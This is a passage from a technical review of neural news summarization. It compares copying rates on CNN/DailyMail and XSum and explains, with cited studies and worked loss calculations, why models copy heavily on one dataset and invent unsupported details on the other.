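Other researchers report different rates for the same reference summaries. Liu and Lapata (2019), in *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders*, and Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable N-gram Objective on Abstractive Summarization*, give bigram rates for both datasets, and *HiStruct+* (2022) gives rates for CNN/DailyMail only. Where a cell in this table has two figures, the first is for CNN and the second for the Daily Mail:

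| Novel n-grams (%) | CNN/DailyMail unigrams | CNN/DailyMail bigrams | XSum unigrams | XSum bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayan and colleagues | 16.75 / 17.03 | 54.33 / 53.78 | 35.76 | 83.45 |
| Brahman and colleagues | 17.00 | 53.91 | 35.76 | 83.45 |
| Liu and Lapata | – | 52.90 / 52.16 | – | 83.31 |
| Hasan and colleagues | 13.20 | 52.77 | 35.76 | 83.45 |
| *HiStruct+* | 13.97 | 51.79 | – | – |
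| Durmus and colleagues | 12.40 | 51.03 | 39.20 | 84.98 |
| Fabbri and colleagues | 19.50 | 56.88 | – | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | – | 62.22 | – | 88.13 |

The table makes the agreement on XSum look stronger than it is. Hasan and colleagues and Brahman and colleagues give the same XSum rates as Narayan and colleagues, to two decimal places, for all four n-gram lengths. They probably took the rates from Narayan and colleagues, which would make the three sets of rates a single measurement. If so, Hasan and colleagues also compare a CNN/DailyMail rate from their own program with an XSum rate from someone else's.

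The rates from Zhu and colleagues are the outliers. They counted words before tokenization, the step that separates punctuation from words. If they counted bigrams in the same way, full stops attached to words would have created extra novel bigrams. This would affect CNN/DailyMail more, because its summaries have nearly four sentences each and XSum's have one. Consistent with this, their rate is about 8 points above Narayan and colleagues' for CNN/DailyMail and 5 points above it for XSum, although XSum's rate also has less room to rise because it is closer to 100%.

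The difference between Durmus and colleagues' results and those of Narayan and colleagues is harder to explain. Durmus and colleagues found fewer new words in CNN/DailyMail but more in XSum, so their rate of new unigrams is 3.2 times as high for XSum as for CNN/DailyMail, compared with 2.1 times in Narayan and colleagues' results. A different rule for splitting text into words or handling capital letters would normally move both rates in the same direction, so the two teams must have differed in more than one choice or prepared one of the datasets differently.

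Several of the novel-unigram rates for CNN/DailyMail are between 12% and 14%, so the 17% in the original XSum paper may be somewhat high. With the rates from Durmus and colleagues, CNN/DailyMail summaries have about seven new words each and XSum summaries about nine, which is still a small difference. New words alone would then make 23% of the bigrams in CNN/DailyMail summaries novel. The measured figure is 51%, which slightly strengthens the evidence for reordering and fusion.

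Coverage is just as sensitive to such choices. Hasan and colleagues report an "abstractivity" of 38.75% for CNN/DailyMail and 75.70% for XSum. If this score were one minus coverage, it should be close to their novel unigram rates of 13.20% and 35.76%. Their program most likely ignored single-word matches, as the pseudocode by Grusky and colleagues does if followed literally. If so, about 61% of the words in CNN/DailyMail summaries belong to copied fragments of at least two words, compared with 24% in XSum.

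Every paper that reports both datasets finds a large gap in novel bigrams, from 26 percentage points in Zhu and colleagues to 34 in Durmus and colleagues. All of them report a rate of at least 51% for CNN/DailyMail.

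## Why do models trained on CNN/DailyMail copy so much?

Models trained on CNN/DailyMail copy far more than the journalists whose summaries they learn from. Durmus and colleagues sorted the sentences of four such models into the same categories as the reference sentences, according to how a writer could have produced them from the article. The first four columns of figures are percentages of sentences:

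| | Exact copy of an article sentence | Continuous part of one | One with words deleted | Pieces of several, joined in order | Novel trigrams (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries | 1.39 | 2.14 | 9.27 | 27.79 | 71.22 |
| Pointer-generator | 35.45 | 34.18 | 15.45 | 12.51 | 7.42 |
| FastRL | 8.94 | 40.06 | 39.64 | 5.06 | 20.74 |
| Bottom-Up | 7.65 | 17.98 | 36.75 | 28.63 | 22.40 |
| BertSum | – | 13.73 | 53.40 | 20.57 | 23.09 |

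See, Liu and Manning designed the pointer-generator. FastRL selects article sentences and then rewrites them, Bottom-Up first selects the words it may copy, and BertSum is Liu and Lapata's summarizer built on BERT. Cutting and joining article text could produce about 41% of the reference sentences, but 88% to 98% of the models' sentences. Only 0.62% of the pointer-generator's words are new. At about 60 words per summary, that is roughly one new word in every three summaries, compared with about seven in each reference summary.

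Journalists often base a highlight on a single article sentence. In *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization*, Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2019) matched reference sentences to article sentences by shared words, which allows for some rewording, and traced 62% of them to one article sentence. The models also work mostly from single sentences, but they don't reword them.

The same architecture copies much less after training on XSum. 91.27% of the pointer-generator's trigrams are novel, compared with 96.05% in the references, and none of its sentences is a copy or a shortened version of a single article sentence. So the training data have a large influence on how much a model copies. But they can't be the whole explanation, because the model's share of novel trigrams is 5 percentage points below that of the references on XSum and 64 points below on CNN/DailyMail.

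### How the pointer-generator copies

The pointer-generator is useful for studying this gap because it has an explicit switch between copying and writing. Earlier networks could produce only words from a fixed vocabulary and often replaced rare words with more common ones. See and colleagues added a way to copy words directly from the article.

At each step, the network produces two sets of probabilities. The *generator* gives a probability to every word in a vocabulary of 50,000. The *pointer* gives a probability to every word in the article, using the network's *attention*, a set of weights that add up to one and determine how much each article word contributes at that step. A number between 0 and 1, called p_gen, mixes the two:

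P(w) = p_gen × P_generator(w) + (1 − p_gen) × P_pointer(w)

P_pointer for a word is the sum of the attention weights on each of its occurrences in the article, so it is zero for a word that doesn't occur there. The network recalculates p_gen for every word it produces, and it learns when to copy only from the ordinary loss on the reference summaries.

A high p_gen allows the model to use a new word but doesn't by itself make one likely. Suppose the model is summarizing the library article from earlier, which ends with "The council will reopen the building in May", and has just written "the council will". The generator gives "restore" a probability of 0.10 and "reopen" 0.05, and the pointer gives "reopen" 0.80. If p_gen is 0.2, the total for "reopen" is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.65, and the total for "restore" is 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02. Even if p_gen is 0.8, "reopen" is still more likely, at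 0.20 compared with 0.08 for "restore".

*To Point or Not to Point* (Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) recorded p_gen, the weight a model gives to generating a word from its vocabulary rather than copying it from the article, for every word the model wrote on the two test sets. The average p_gen was 0.204 after training on CNN/DailyMail and 0.828 after training on XSum. The XSum model used the pointer mainly to copy names and quotations.

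On CNN/DailyMail, the average p_gen (the probability of generating a word rather than copying it) overstates how much new wording the model produces. Full stops make up 5% of the words and punctuation marks in its output but 22% of the total p_gen. Without them, the average is about 0.17. The model mainly uses the generator to end a copied sentence early or to join one copied clause to another.

See and colleagues report that the average p_gen rose from about 0.30 to 0.53 during training, but was only 0.17 when the finished model wrote summaries. They think this is probably because the model receives the journalist's previous words during training, but only its own afterward. When the journalist uses a word that doesn't continue any passage in the article, the model has no passage to keep copying. When the model writes alone, the previous word is usually one it has just copied, so the next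 word in the article is an obvious choice.

### Forcing the model to write

A model that rarely rewords might still be able to do so. To find out, Wilber and colleagues raised p_gen while the CNN/DailyMail model was writing:

new p_gen = p_min + (1 − p_min) × p_gen

Setting p_min to 0 changes nothing, while setting it to 1 removes the pointer's influence. One test article reports that the footballer Raheem Sterling, 20, isn't ready to sign a new contract with Liverpool and has scored six goals this season, one fewer than Stoke's Jon Walters.

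With p_min at 0, the summary begins "raheem sterling has admitted he is not ready to sign a new contract". This is the start of the article's first sentence, with a full stop added. The next two sentences are about his six goals, and the second includes the comparison with Walters. With p_min at 0.25 and at 0.50, the first sentence stays the same and the model writes "the england international has managed just six goals this season" twice.

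At 0.75, the model replaces some words: "contract" becomes "deal", "managed" becomes "scored", and Sterling becomes "the 20-year-old". But his goal count is now six in one sentence and three in the next. At 1, the summary opens with "man utd face manchester city in the premier league on saturday", which is unrelated to the article. It then describes a striker with four goals and a 19-year-old with three, and ends by inviting readers to click for the latest Premier League news. The model probably learned this last line from its training data, since the reference summary for the same article also ends with a link to Liverpool news.

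The mixing formula helps explain why raising p_min has little effect until it is high. In the library example, setting p_min to 0.5 raises p_gen from 0.2 to 0.6, but "reopen" still has a probability of 0.35, compared with 0.06 for "restore". "Restore" becomes the more likely word only when the pointer has almost no weight, and the resulting summary, "the council will restore the building", makes a claim that isn't in the article.

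Wilber and colleagues found the same pattern in other articles and concluded that the model can make simple substitutions but can't write complex paraphrases that stay faithful. This generator may have had too little training, though, so the experiment doesn't show that neural networks in general can't paraphrase. *Point-less* suggests that the network learns to use the pointer early in training and then keeps relying on it, which leaves the generator poorly trained.

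The loss function makes this plausible. Suppose the journalist also wrote "reopen". With a p_gen of 0.2, the model gives the word a probability of 0.65, for a loss of 0.43. Raising the generator's own probability for "reopen" from 0.05 to 0.10 would reduce the loss only to 0.42. In a network without a pointer, the same improvement would reduce the loss from 3.00 to 2.30. Once the pointer predicts a word well, training the generator to predict it too barely reduces the loss.

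### Copying is the first thing a model learns

The pretrained models BART and Pegasus copy heavily after fine-tuning on CNN/DailyMail, even though neither has a pointer or any other separate copying component. In *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) saved each model at ten stages of fine-tuning and used every saved version to summarize the same 800 articles.

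At the first of these stages, the summaries overlapped heavily with the articles, probably because the pretrained models already tended to reproduce their input. The overlap then fell. Although XSum required a larger change in behavior than CNN/DailyMail, BART reached the XSum references' level of new wording after about 10% of training and Pegasus after about 30%. On CNN/DailyMail, the overlap stopped falling after about 30% of training for BART and 60% for Pegasus, when both models were still copying much more than the references did.

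Goyal and colleagues suspected that the models were learning mainly from the easier examples. They took 1,000 training examples from each dataset and measured how many bigrams each summary shared with its article. They then compared the quarter with the most overlap to the quarter with the least. BART gave much higher probabilities to the words of the high-overlap summaries on CNN/DailyMail, but the difference was small on XSum.

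Copying is easier to learn than new wording because the same rule applies to every article: find the passage being copied and write its next word. New wording has no equally general rule, since the right paraphrase depends on the article and the journalist. The copying rule works well for many summaries in CNN/DailyMail but almost none in XSum.

BART became better at predicting the low-overlap summaries as training went on, but it still gave their words lower probability than those of the high-overlap summaries, so the improvement hardly affected what the model wrote. Goyal and colleagues also tried starting with a version of BART already fine-tuned on XSum. Its first summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles were highly abstractive, but a small amount of further training brought the copying back.

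Changing the loss did reduce copying. After 3,000 of 8,000 training steps, the researchers began leaving out the words that the model predicted most easily, roughly a fifth of the total. For the reference summary "Milan goalkeeper Dida is partially successful against a two-match UEFA ban", the later steps ignored "Dida" and nearly always ignored "goalkeeper", but still used "partially", "successful" and "against", which the journalist had not copied from the article. The resulting model came close to the reference summaries' level of new wording. Because the articles and summaries were unchanged, this is good evidence that training on easily predicted words keeps the model copying.

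Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty*, measured the same two models' uncertainty about each word as *entropy*, which is low when one word has most of the probability and high when many words share it. On CNN/DailyMail, the median entropy was 0.95 when the model produced a bigram from the article and 2.27 when it produced a new one. This is like choosing among roughly 2.6 equally likely words in the first case and 9.7 in the second. On XSum the medians were closer, at 1.20 and 1.75.

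Uncertainty on CNN/DailyMail was greatest at the start of a sentence and dropped sharply within the first fifth of it. After reading the summaries, Xu and colleagues concluded that the model is uncertain while selecting a sentence to copy, then copies the rest with little uncertainty. On XSum, uncertainty stayed fairly steady until about four-fifths of the way through the sentence.

### Choosing the likeliest word

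A model that had learned the journalists' habits perfectly could still copy more than they do because of *decoding*, the procedure that turns its probabilities into text. Suppose that in a certain type of context, half of the reference summaries copy the article's next word, and the other half are split evenly among five paraphrases. A perfectly trained model would give the copied word a probability of 50% and each paraphrase 10%. *Greedy decoding*, which always picks the most likely word, would copy every time.

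Greedy decoding can copy every time even when most journalists paraphrased. If 20% of journalists copied the word and 10% used each of eight paraphrases, copying would still be the most common single choice. *Sampling*, which picks words at random according to their probabilities, would copy 20% of the time, as the journalists did.

Beam search can strengthen the effect, because it compares whole sequences of words and copied sequences are very predictable. For example, the first word of a ten-word copied sentence might have a probability of 0.2 and the other nine words 0.9 each, which gives the sentence a probability of 0.2 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.077. A reworded sentence of the same length might start with a likelier word, at 0.4, but continue with probabilities of 0.6, which gives 0.4 × 0.6⁹, or about 0.004. Greedy decoding would choose the reworded sentence because of its first word. Beam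 search can keep both beginnings and then choose the copy, which is about 19 times as probable.

Researchers have measured this kind of amplification in machine translation, where some training pairs mistakenly contain a copy of the source sentence instead of a translation. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) found such copies in 1.1% to 2.0% of the pairs in two datasets. The paper's English–French model produced copies 2.6% of the time with greedy decoding and 3.5% with a beam of 20. The model gave the first word of a copy a low probability, in line with the frequency of such mistakes in the data, but after three copied words it was almost certain to continue copying.

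Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, added pairs to their training data in which the translation was a copy of the source sentence. When about 10% of the pairs were copies, beam search produced about 50% copies. Drawing 100 random translations from the same model and choosing the one most similar to the others brought the rate below 10%. Most of the excess copying therefore came from the way beam search selected its output.

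These percentages do not apply to summarization, where copying is often legitimate and usually covers only part of a reference summary. But CNN/DailyMail meets both conditions for amplification, because copying is common and a copied passage is easy to continue. XSum's references contain so few four-word copies that a model has little copying to amplify.

### Why ROUGE did not discourage copying

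Researchers compared summarization models mainly by their ROUGE scores, which favored models that copied on CNN/DailyMail. Taking an article's first three sentences gave a ROUGE-1 of 40.3, slightly higher than the 39.5 scored by the best version of the pointer-generator. ROUGE did not directly cause the pointer-generator to copy, though, because it was not part of the model's loss.

See and colleagues give two reasons. News articles put the most important information first, and journalists can choose and phrase the three or four highlights in many valid ways. A model can't predict which way the journalist chose, so the safest strategy is to keep the article's early content and original wording.

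See and colleagues give the example of a story about people smugglers who offer discounts to migrants. The reference summary reads "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". They suggest "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" as an equally valid summary, but it shares no words with the reference and gets a ROUGE score of zero. Copying the article's 25-word opening sentence in full scores 17.1 on ROUGE-1 and 6.1 on ROUGE-2, because the sentence shares "a", "cnn" and "investigation" with the reference.

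Reducing copying could therefore lower a model's ROUGE scores. Weber, Shekhar and colleagues (2018), in *Controlling Decoding for More Abstractive Summaries with Copy-Based Networks*, used the trained pointer-generator but changed the beam search to penalize partial summaries whose average p_gen was below 0.4. The share of 25-word sequences in the summaries that came directly from the article fell from 28.7% to 3.9%, and ROUGE-1 fell from 38.8 to 36.2. Some of the ROUGE loss may come from length, since the new summaries were about ten words shorter. Weber and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, so their results don't show whether the less extractive summaries were also less accurate.

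### What copying prevents, and what it does not

Copying also made summaries more accurate. See and colleagues compared the pointer-generator with a similar network without a pointer. In one article, Nigeria's new president, Muhammadu Buhari, is confident that his administration can "thwart criminals" who contribute to the country's instability. The network without a pointer wrote that the administration was confident it could "destabilize nigeria's economy". It seems to have replaced the rare word "thwart" with a more familiar one and continued the sentence from that word. It also could not write Buhari's name because the name was not in its vocabulary.

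Another article reports Andy Murray's victory over Dominic Thiem at a tennis tournament in Miami. The network without a pointer got the score wrong and named the loser as Bedene, whom the article mentions for beating Thiem at an earlier event. The pointer-generator correctly wrote that Murray "defeated dominic thiem 3-6 6-4, 6-1". The word "defeated" is new, but the name and the numbers, where a substitution would have been most harmful, came from the article.

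Choosing more likely words also tends to make CNN/DailyMail summaries more faithful. In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people rate summaries written by BART. The raters judged 98.0% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries fully faithful with beam search, 92.5% with greedy decoding and 81.5% with sampling. On XSum, where the most likely words are less often copies, beam search was no better than greedy decoding.

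Most of the remaining errors arise where the model joins copied pieces of text. In its summary of the Nigerian story, the pointer-generator wrote that Buhari planned "to aggressively fight corruption in the northeast part of nigeria". Every word is in the article, but the sentence is an intrinsic hallucination because Buhari promised to curb violence in the northeast, whereas the corruption affects the whole country.

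Durmus and colleagues found that most of the unfaithful sentences from CNN/DailyMail models were wrongly joined fragments of this kind. In one of their examples, an article about the death of the world's oldest person gives her birth date as March 5, 1898, but the Bottom-Up model wrote that she "has died on March 5, 1898". *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention* (Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan, 2019) traced the pointer-generator's factual errors to its attention, which sometimes jumps between unrelated parts of the article.

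The risk of combining sentences depends on how a model joins them. Lebanoff and colleagues asked people to judge sentences that combined two article sentences, and found that 38.3% of those written by five models were unfaithful. When a model joined two passages of similar length, 83% of the results were faithful, compared with 53% when it replaced a pronoun or description with another description of the same person or thing. By their count, the pointer-generator combined sentences only 6% of the time, compared with 32% for the journalists' reference summaries, so it avoided most of these errors. The journalists' combined sentences were rated faithful 88% of the time, which suggests that combining sentences is not inherently unsafe, although the raters often disagreed with one another.

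A summary can mislead even when it copies only whole sentences or clauses. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, collected 1,600 summaries that 16 extractive systems had made from 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. One article begins by saying that most climbers who attempt Mount Everest fail to reach the top. It then says that they leave thousands of pounds of trash behind, and "That's why" an Indian army team plans to clean up the mountain. One system kept the first sentence and the one about the army but left out the trash, so its summary gives the climbers' failure as the reason for the expedition.

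People found at least one problem in 30.3% of the 1,600 summaries. Most problems were milder than the one in the Everest example, such as a pronoun with nothing to refer to. In only 3.9% of the summaries did a pronoun or similar expression refer to the wrong thing, as "that" does in the Everest summary, and 1.1% had a false connection between statements. Taking the first three sentences of the article produced the fewest problems, probably because neighboring sentences keep most of their context.

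## Why do models trained on XSum invent details?

Models trained on XSum invent details mainly because the BBC summaries they learn from usually contain something the article does not support. The models' summaries usually do too.

Maynez and colleagues measured both. They took 500 random articles from the XSum test set and five summaries of each, one by a BBC journalist and four by models. Three trained annotators read each summary beside its article, marked every word or phrase that the article did not support, and labeled it as intrinsic or extrinsic. The figures are percentages of summaries:

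| | Any hallucination | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Hallucinated but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC references | 76.9 | 73.1 | 7.4 | – |
| Pointer-generator | 75.3 | 63.3 | 19.9 | 2.6 |
| Convolutional network | 78.5 | 71.5 | 17.7 | 5.4 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 79.3 | 68.1 | 19.1 | 4.6 |
| Transformer started from BERT | 73.1 | 64.1 | 16.9 | 7.8 |

Narayan, Cohen and Lapata designed the convolutional network for XSum. The Transformer is the type of network used in BERT and most later language models.

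A summary counts as hallucinated in this table only if all three annotators marked the same word. A looser rule would give much higher rates. Maynez and colleagues selected the model summaries with at least one marked hallucination for a second round. This gave them 1,869 out of 2,000 (93%), presumably because one annotator's mark was enough, compared with about 1,530 under the strict rule.

Extrinsic hallucinations covered an average of about 8.6 words per reference summary, more than a third of its length. XSum summaries contain a similar number of new words, but the two sets of words are not the same.

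All the models' summaries contain extrinsic hallucinations, or details missing from the article, less often than the references written by journalists. But the models misrepresent the article more than twice as often as the references do, which the references alone cannot explain. Some of the models' sentences barely make sense. For example, the convolutional network generated a sentence saying that a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine".

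In the second round, the annotators used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the models' hallucinated summaries were true. Maynez and colleagues left out the reference summaries, which they presumed to be true. They write that over 90% of the BERT-based model's hallucinations were false, but 7.8 true summaries out of every 73.1 hallucinated ones means 89% were false. Both figures probably overstate how often a single added detail was wrong, because a summary counted as true only if all three annotators judged everything in it to be true.

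Pretraining made extrinsic hallucinations more accurate but not much rarer. The two Transformers have the same design, but 10% of their extrinsic hallucinations were true with BERT's pretraining and 5% without it. After training on XSum, the pointer-generator mostly generated words instead of copying them (its average p_gen was 0.828). It had the fewest extrinsic hallucinations but the most intrinsic ones.

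### What the article leaves out

News stories usually introduce people and places in full at the top and use shorter forms afterward. XSum removes the first sentence, and Hugging Face's loading script also omits the headline, so the model's input lacks both parts of the story where a BBC reader would first learn who it is about.

Goyal and colleagues analyze one training example word by word. The reference announces that "Bristol flanker Jack Lam" has a new two-year contract with "the Championship club until 2018". In the article, Lam has turned down interest from elsewhere and wants to finish his rugby career at Bristol. Several details in the reference are missing:

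| In the reference | Type of detail | In the article |
|---|---|---|
| "Jack" | First name | Only the surname |
| "flanker" | Role | No playing position |
| "Championship" | Competition | Only "the club" |
| "until 2018" | Date | Lam joined in 2014 and is now 28 |

Goyal and colleagues also classify "two" in "two-year" as unsupported. This is debatable, since Lam says in the article that "two more years takes me up to 30".

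Other references contain places or nationalities that are not in the article, such as "UK" in the sentence about scientists studying horse chestnut trees. But some references are fully supported. One says that a public pool in Derby is to stay open for another year, and the article says that the council has committed to this.

When the article lacks a detail of this sort, a model often supplies one. Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021), in *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, discuss a story about Gary Price, who was suspended for five months from his duties at Powys council in Wales. The article doesn't state his position. The reference summary calls him a county councillor, which a careful reader could work out from a quotation about the council's code of conduct for members. A model's summary calls him the council's chief executive. Another summary describes Hyundai as a "US carmaker",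 although the article calls it a South Korean firm.

Models also add details where the journalist added none. *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Nan, Nallapati and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the article describes a study of coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands, and the reference summary mentions only researchers and a gene. BART, fine-tuned on XSum, wrote that people in those two countries were likely to drink less coffee "than those in the UK", which the article never mentions. In another example, the reference summary is the opening of a first-person column by a footballer and doesn't name her, but BART added the name Becky Lawrence.

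Nan and colleagues measured how often BART wrote names that were missing from the article, using test articles whose reference summaries contain only names found in the article. The rate was 6.4% of names after training on XSum, compared with 0.6% after training on CNN/DailyMail. When the researchers removed the XSum training pairs with unsupported names, the rate fell to 1.8%. This is strong evidence that BART learned from the XSum references to add unsupported names.

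### Are CNN/DailyMail's references any better?

Nan and colleagues also checked the references themselves, using a program that recognizes names. It found an average of 2.08 names per XSum test reference, 79% of which also appeared in the article. In CNN/DailyMail, it found an average of 4.87 names per reference, 97% of which appeared in the article.

This check is lenient. It ignores dates and numbers, and it counts a full name as present if any word of it appears in the article, so neither "Jack" nor "2018" would count as missing from the Lam story. Even so, a third of XSum's training references contained at least one missing name, compared with about 3% of the sentences in CNN/DailyMail.

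Human readers find more unsupported content in both datasets. Tejaswin and colleagues labeled 200 references from each by hand, looking for names, dates and events missing from the article and for claims it didn't support. For *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (2022), researchers read 500 XSum references and 100 from CNN/DailyMail, and made small edits to the unfaithful ones.

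| | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Names missing from the article (Nan and colleagues) | 21% | 3% |
| References with missing names or evidence (Tejaswin and colleagues) | 54% | 18% |
| References that needed editing (*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*) | about 90% | about 30% |

The two studies that used human readers found different rates, but in both, unsupported content was three times as common in XSum references as in CNN/DailyMail references. The gap is even larger per sentence, because a CNN/DailyMail reference has nearly four sentences and an XSum reference has one. The 77% that Maynez and colleagues found for XSum is between the two studies' estimates. Part of the difference between the studies must come from how much readers are willing to infer. Two researchers from the 2021 study labeled the references independently,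 and their first labels matched for only 73% of the XSum examples and 68% of the CNN/DailyMail ones.

A CNN/DailyMail reference summary can include details that the article doesn't support, even when the article is complete. In *SUMMVIS*, Vig, Kryściński and colleagues (2021) found a reference summary that names Timothy Winslow, who does not appear in the article. They suspect the name came from other information on the web page, such as the author's name. If many reference summaries of first-person articles include names this way, a model could learn to add a name when it summarizes any such article. Pegasus, fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, copied several sentences from this article and then inserted the name David Wheeler.

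Two models fine-tuned on XSum summarized the same article. Both summaries began with a phrase about a "series of letters from African-American journalists", followed by different names, neither of which was in the article. Vig and colleagues suggest that the models had memorized the phrase from XSum.

Models trained on CNN/DailyMail rarely insert details like "David Wheeler". In *Unsupervised Token-level Hallucination Detection from Summary Generation By-products*, Marfurt and Henderson (2022) found 57 hallucinated words among the 15,700 in 250 BART summaries (0.4%). These words appeared in 23 summaries (9.2%), and more than half of them were intrinsic hallucinations. BART's summaries therefore seem to contain unsupported content less often than the references it learned from, probably because BART mostly copies from the article.

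### Why guessing lowers the loss

In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) call the mismatch between sources and references the main way training data cause hallucination. The loss function explains how this happens. The loss for each word is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the journalist's word.

One example is the first name in the Lam story, where the model has to predict the word after "Bristol flanker". Suppose there are 100 similar training examples in which the article gives only a surname. The reference adds the first name in 95 of them and uses the surname alone in the other five. Suppose also that the model is poor at predicting the right first name, and gives it only a tenth of the total probability it assigns to first names.

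Suppose a cautious model gives the surname a probability of 0.95 and all first names together 0.05, so the right first name gets 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. A guessing model gives the surname 0.05 and all first names together 0.95, so the right first name gets 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095.

| | Loss if the reference has a first name | Loss if it has only the surname | Average over the 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
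| Cautious model | 5.30 | 0.05 | 5.04 |
| Guessing model | 2.35 | 3.00 | 2.39 |

The guessing model's loss is less than half the other model's, even though nine-tenths of the probability it gives to first names is on wrong ones. The loss has no separate penalty for a false name. Whenever the reference contains a first name, uncertainty about which name it is adds the same amount to both models' losses, −log 0.1 = 2.30. The models differ only in the total probability they give to first names.

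The same reasoning applies to any detail. Let q be the share of references that contain it and p the probability with which the model expects it. The average loss is:

L = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) + a constant

The constant is the loss that comes from not knowing which name or date is correct. The average loss L, which statisticians call the *cross-entropy*, is lowest where its slope is zero. This requires q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which holds only when p = q. To minimize L, the model must therefore give a first name or a date a probability equal to how often journalists include one, whether or not the article contains it.

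The references contain no examples of a writer leaving out a name because they didn't know it, so a model doesn't learn to do this from them. The journalists knew the names and left them out only for reasons of style or relevance.

Whether a trained model writes a false name also depends on decoding. If the model spreads the 0.95 probability thinly over thousands of first names, the surname may still be the most likely next word, in which case greedy decoding will choose it. The model is more likely to add a first name when one stands out, perhaps because that name often appears with the surname or in stories about that sport.

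Other details are easier to guess. XSum's stories date from 2010 to 2017, and Lam joined the club in 2014, so a two-year contract can end in only a few different years. "Championship" is even easier to guess if other training stories about Bristol's rugby team mention the league. A model can therefore guess correctly fairly often without any evidence in the article.

### Unsupported words come late in training

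Goyal and colleagues expected models to make fewer factual errors as fine-tuning progressed. To test this, they used a classifier to look for sentences with errors in the summaries that BART and Pegasus generated at ten stages of training.

On XSum, the error rate gradually rose as training continued, although the amount of new wording had leveled off early. On CNN/DailyMail, the error rate followed the amount of new wording. About 30% of the way through training, BART's overlap with the articles dropped suddenly and its errors increased. These rates come from a classifier rather than human readers, so the trends are more informative than the exact levels.

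The probabilities of individual words suggest what the models learned later in training. One XSum article is about a suspect package at the Belfast offices of Naomi Long, a member of parliament. BART learned early to give a high probability to "package", a word in the reference summary that the article supports. It learned "Party" later and remained less confident about it. The article mentions only an "Alliance" politician, so Goyal and colleagues count "Party" as a mild hallucination.

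The Lam reference follows the same pattern. In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues compared the loss for each word with the typical loss for recent words, at three points in the second half of training. "Jack", "Championship", "until" and "2018" were in the upper half every time, and "Lam" was always in the lower half. The separation was imperfect. "Bristol" was in the upper half once, although the article mentions it. The software splits "flanker" into "flank" and "er", and only "flank" had a high loss, because "er" is easy to predict after it.

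Marfurt and Henderson describe a similar effect in BART's summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. The model's uncertainty was high at the first word of a hallucinated phrase and much lower for the rest, so a model can generate most of a false detail with little uncertainty.

The loss function probably explains the late learning. At each step, the *gradient* determines how strongly training raises the network's score for the correct word. Its size is 1 − P, where P is the probability the model already gives that word. The gradient is therefore only 0.05 for a copied word with a probability of 0.95, but 0.95 for "Jack" if the model gives it a probability of 0.05. Once the model predicts the supported words well, most of the remaining adjustment concerns words it can't derive from the article. It can predict those better only by memorizing facts about particular people and places or by learning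 which details journalists usually include.

### Can a true addition be useful?

Maynez and colleagues would accept additions that are true and improve the summary. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) agree, and argue in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* that researchers should not treat all hallucinations alike. In one of their examples, the article reports a speech by "Mr Juncker" to the European Parliament about asylum seekers. BART, fine-tuned on XSum, generated a summary that called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The article contains neither the title nor the first name, but both are correct and help someone who has not read the article.

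To find out how often such additions are true, Cao and colleagues labeled 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 of BART's XSum summaries:

| | Share of all details |
|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 67.7% |
| Added and true | 15.5% |
| Added and false, or impossible to verify | 14.8% |
| In the article, but misused | 1.9% |

By this count, 51% of the added details were true, much higher than the roughly 10% that Maynez and colleagues found for the BERT-based model. Part of the difference comes from counting details individually, since one false detail makes a whole summary false. BART also had more extensive pretraining.

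Some more recent work makes the same distinction. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of hallucinations by large language models, has a category for "benign" ones. If an article says that President Biden visited Japan and the summary calls him Joe Biden, the first name is a benign hallucination because most readers know it.

Cao and colleagues also investigated where BART had learned its true additions. They trained two models to fill in a missing name in a summary, one on XSum and the other on CNN/DailyMail. Many of the true additions were likely under the XSum model but very unlikely under the CNN/DailyMail model. For the additions whose probabilities differed most between the two models, the researchers looked at the ten most similar training articles in each dataset. The added name appeared an average of 2.19 times in the XSum articles and 0.77 times in the CNN/DailyMail articles. BART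 therefore probably learned many of these facts from XSum rather than from its general pretraining.

Models can also add irrelevant details because of associations learned in training. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) describes a Pegasus summary of a story about Americans whose location was too dangerous for an evacuation. The summary mentions Ivan Watson, a CNN correspondent who is not in the article. Other training articles connect Watson with Yemen, which is probably why the model was likely to add his name in this context.

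A model can learn to guess details even when the journalist's summary is true. The journalist wrote "Jack" because that is Lam's first name. From this example, a model can learn that Bristol's Lam is called Jack, and reuse this correctly in another story about him. It can also learn that summaries of rugby stories put a first name before the surname. That pattern applies to every player, but if a player's first name never occurred in training, the model can only choose one that seems likely.

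A fact that a model learned correctly can later become false. *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* (2023) therefore separates "outdated" hallucinations, which were true in the past, from additions that were true when the article appeared and from additions that nobody could verify. XSum's stories end in 2017, when Juncker was president of the Commission. A model that learned his title from them could attach it to his name when summarizing a story from 2020, after he had left office.

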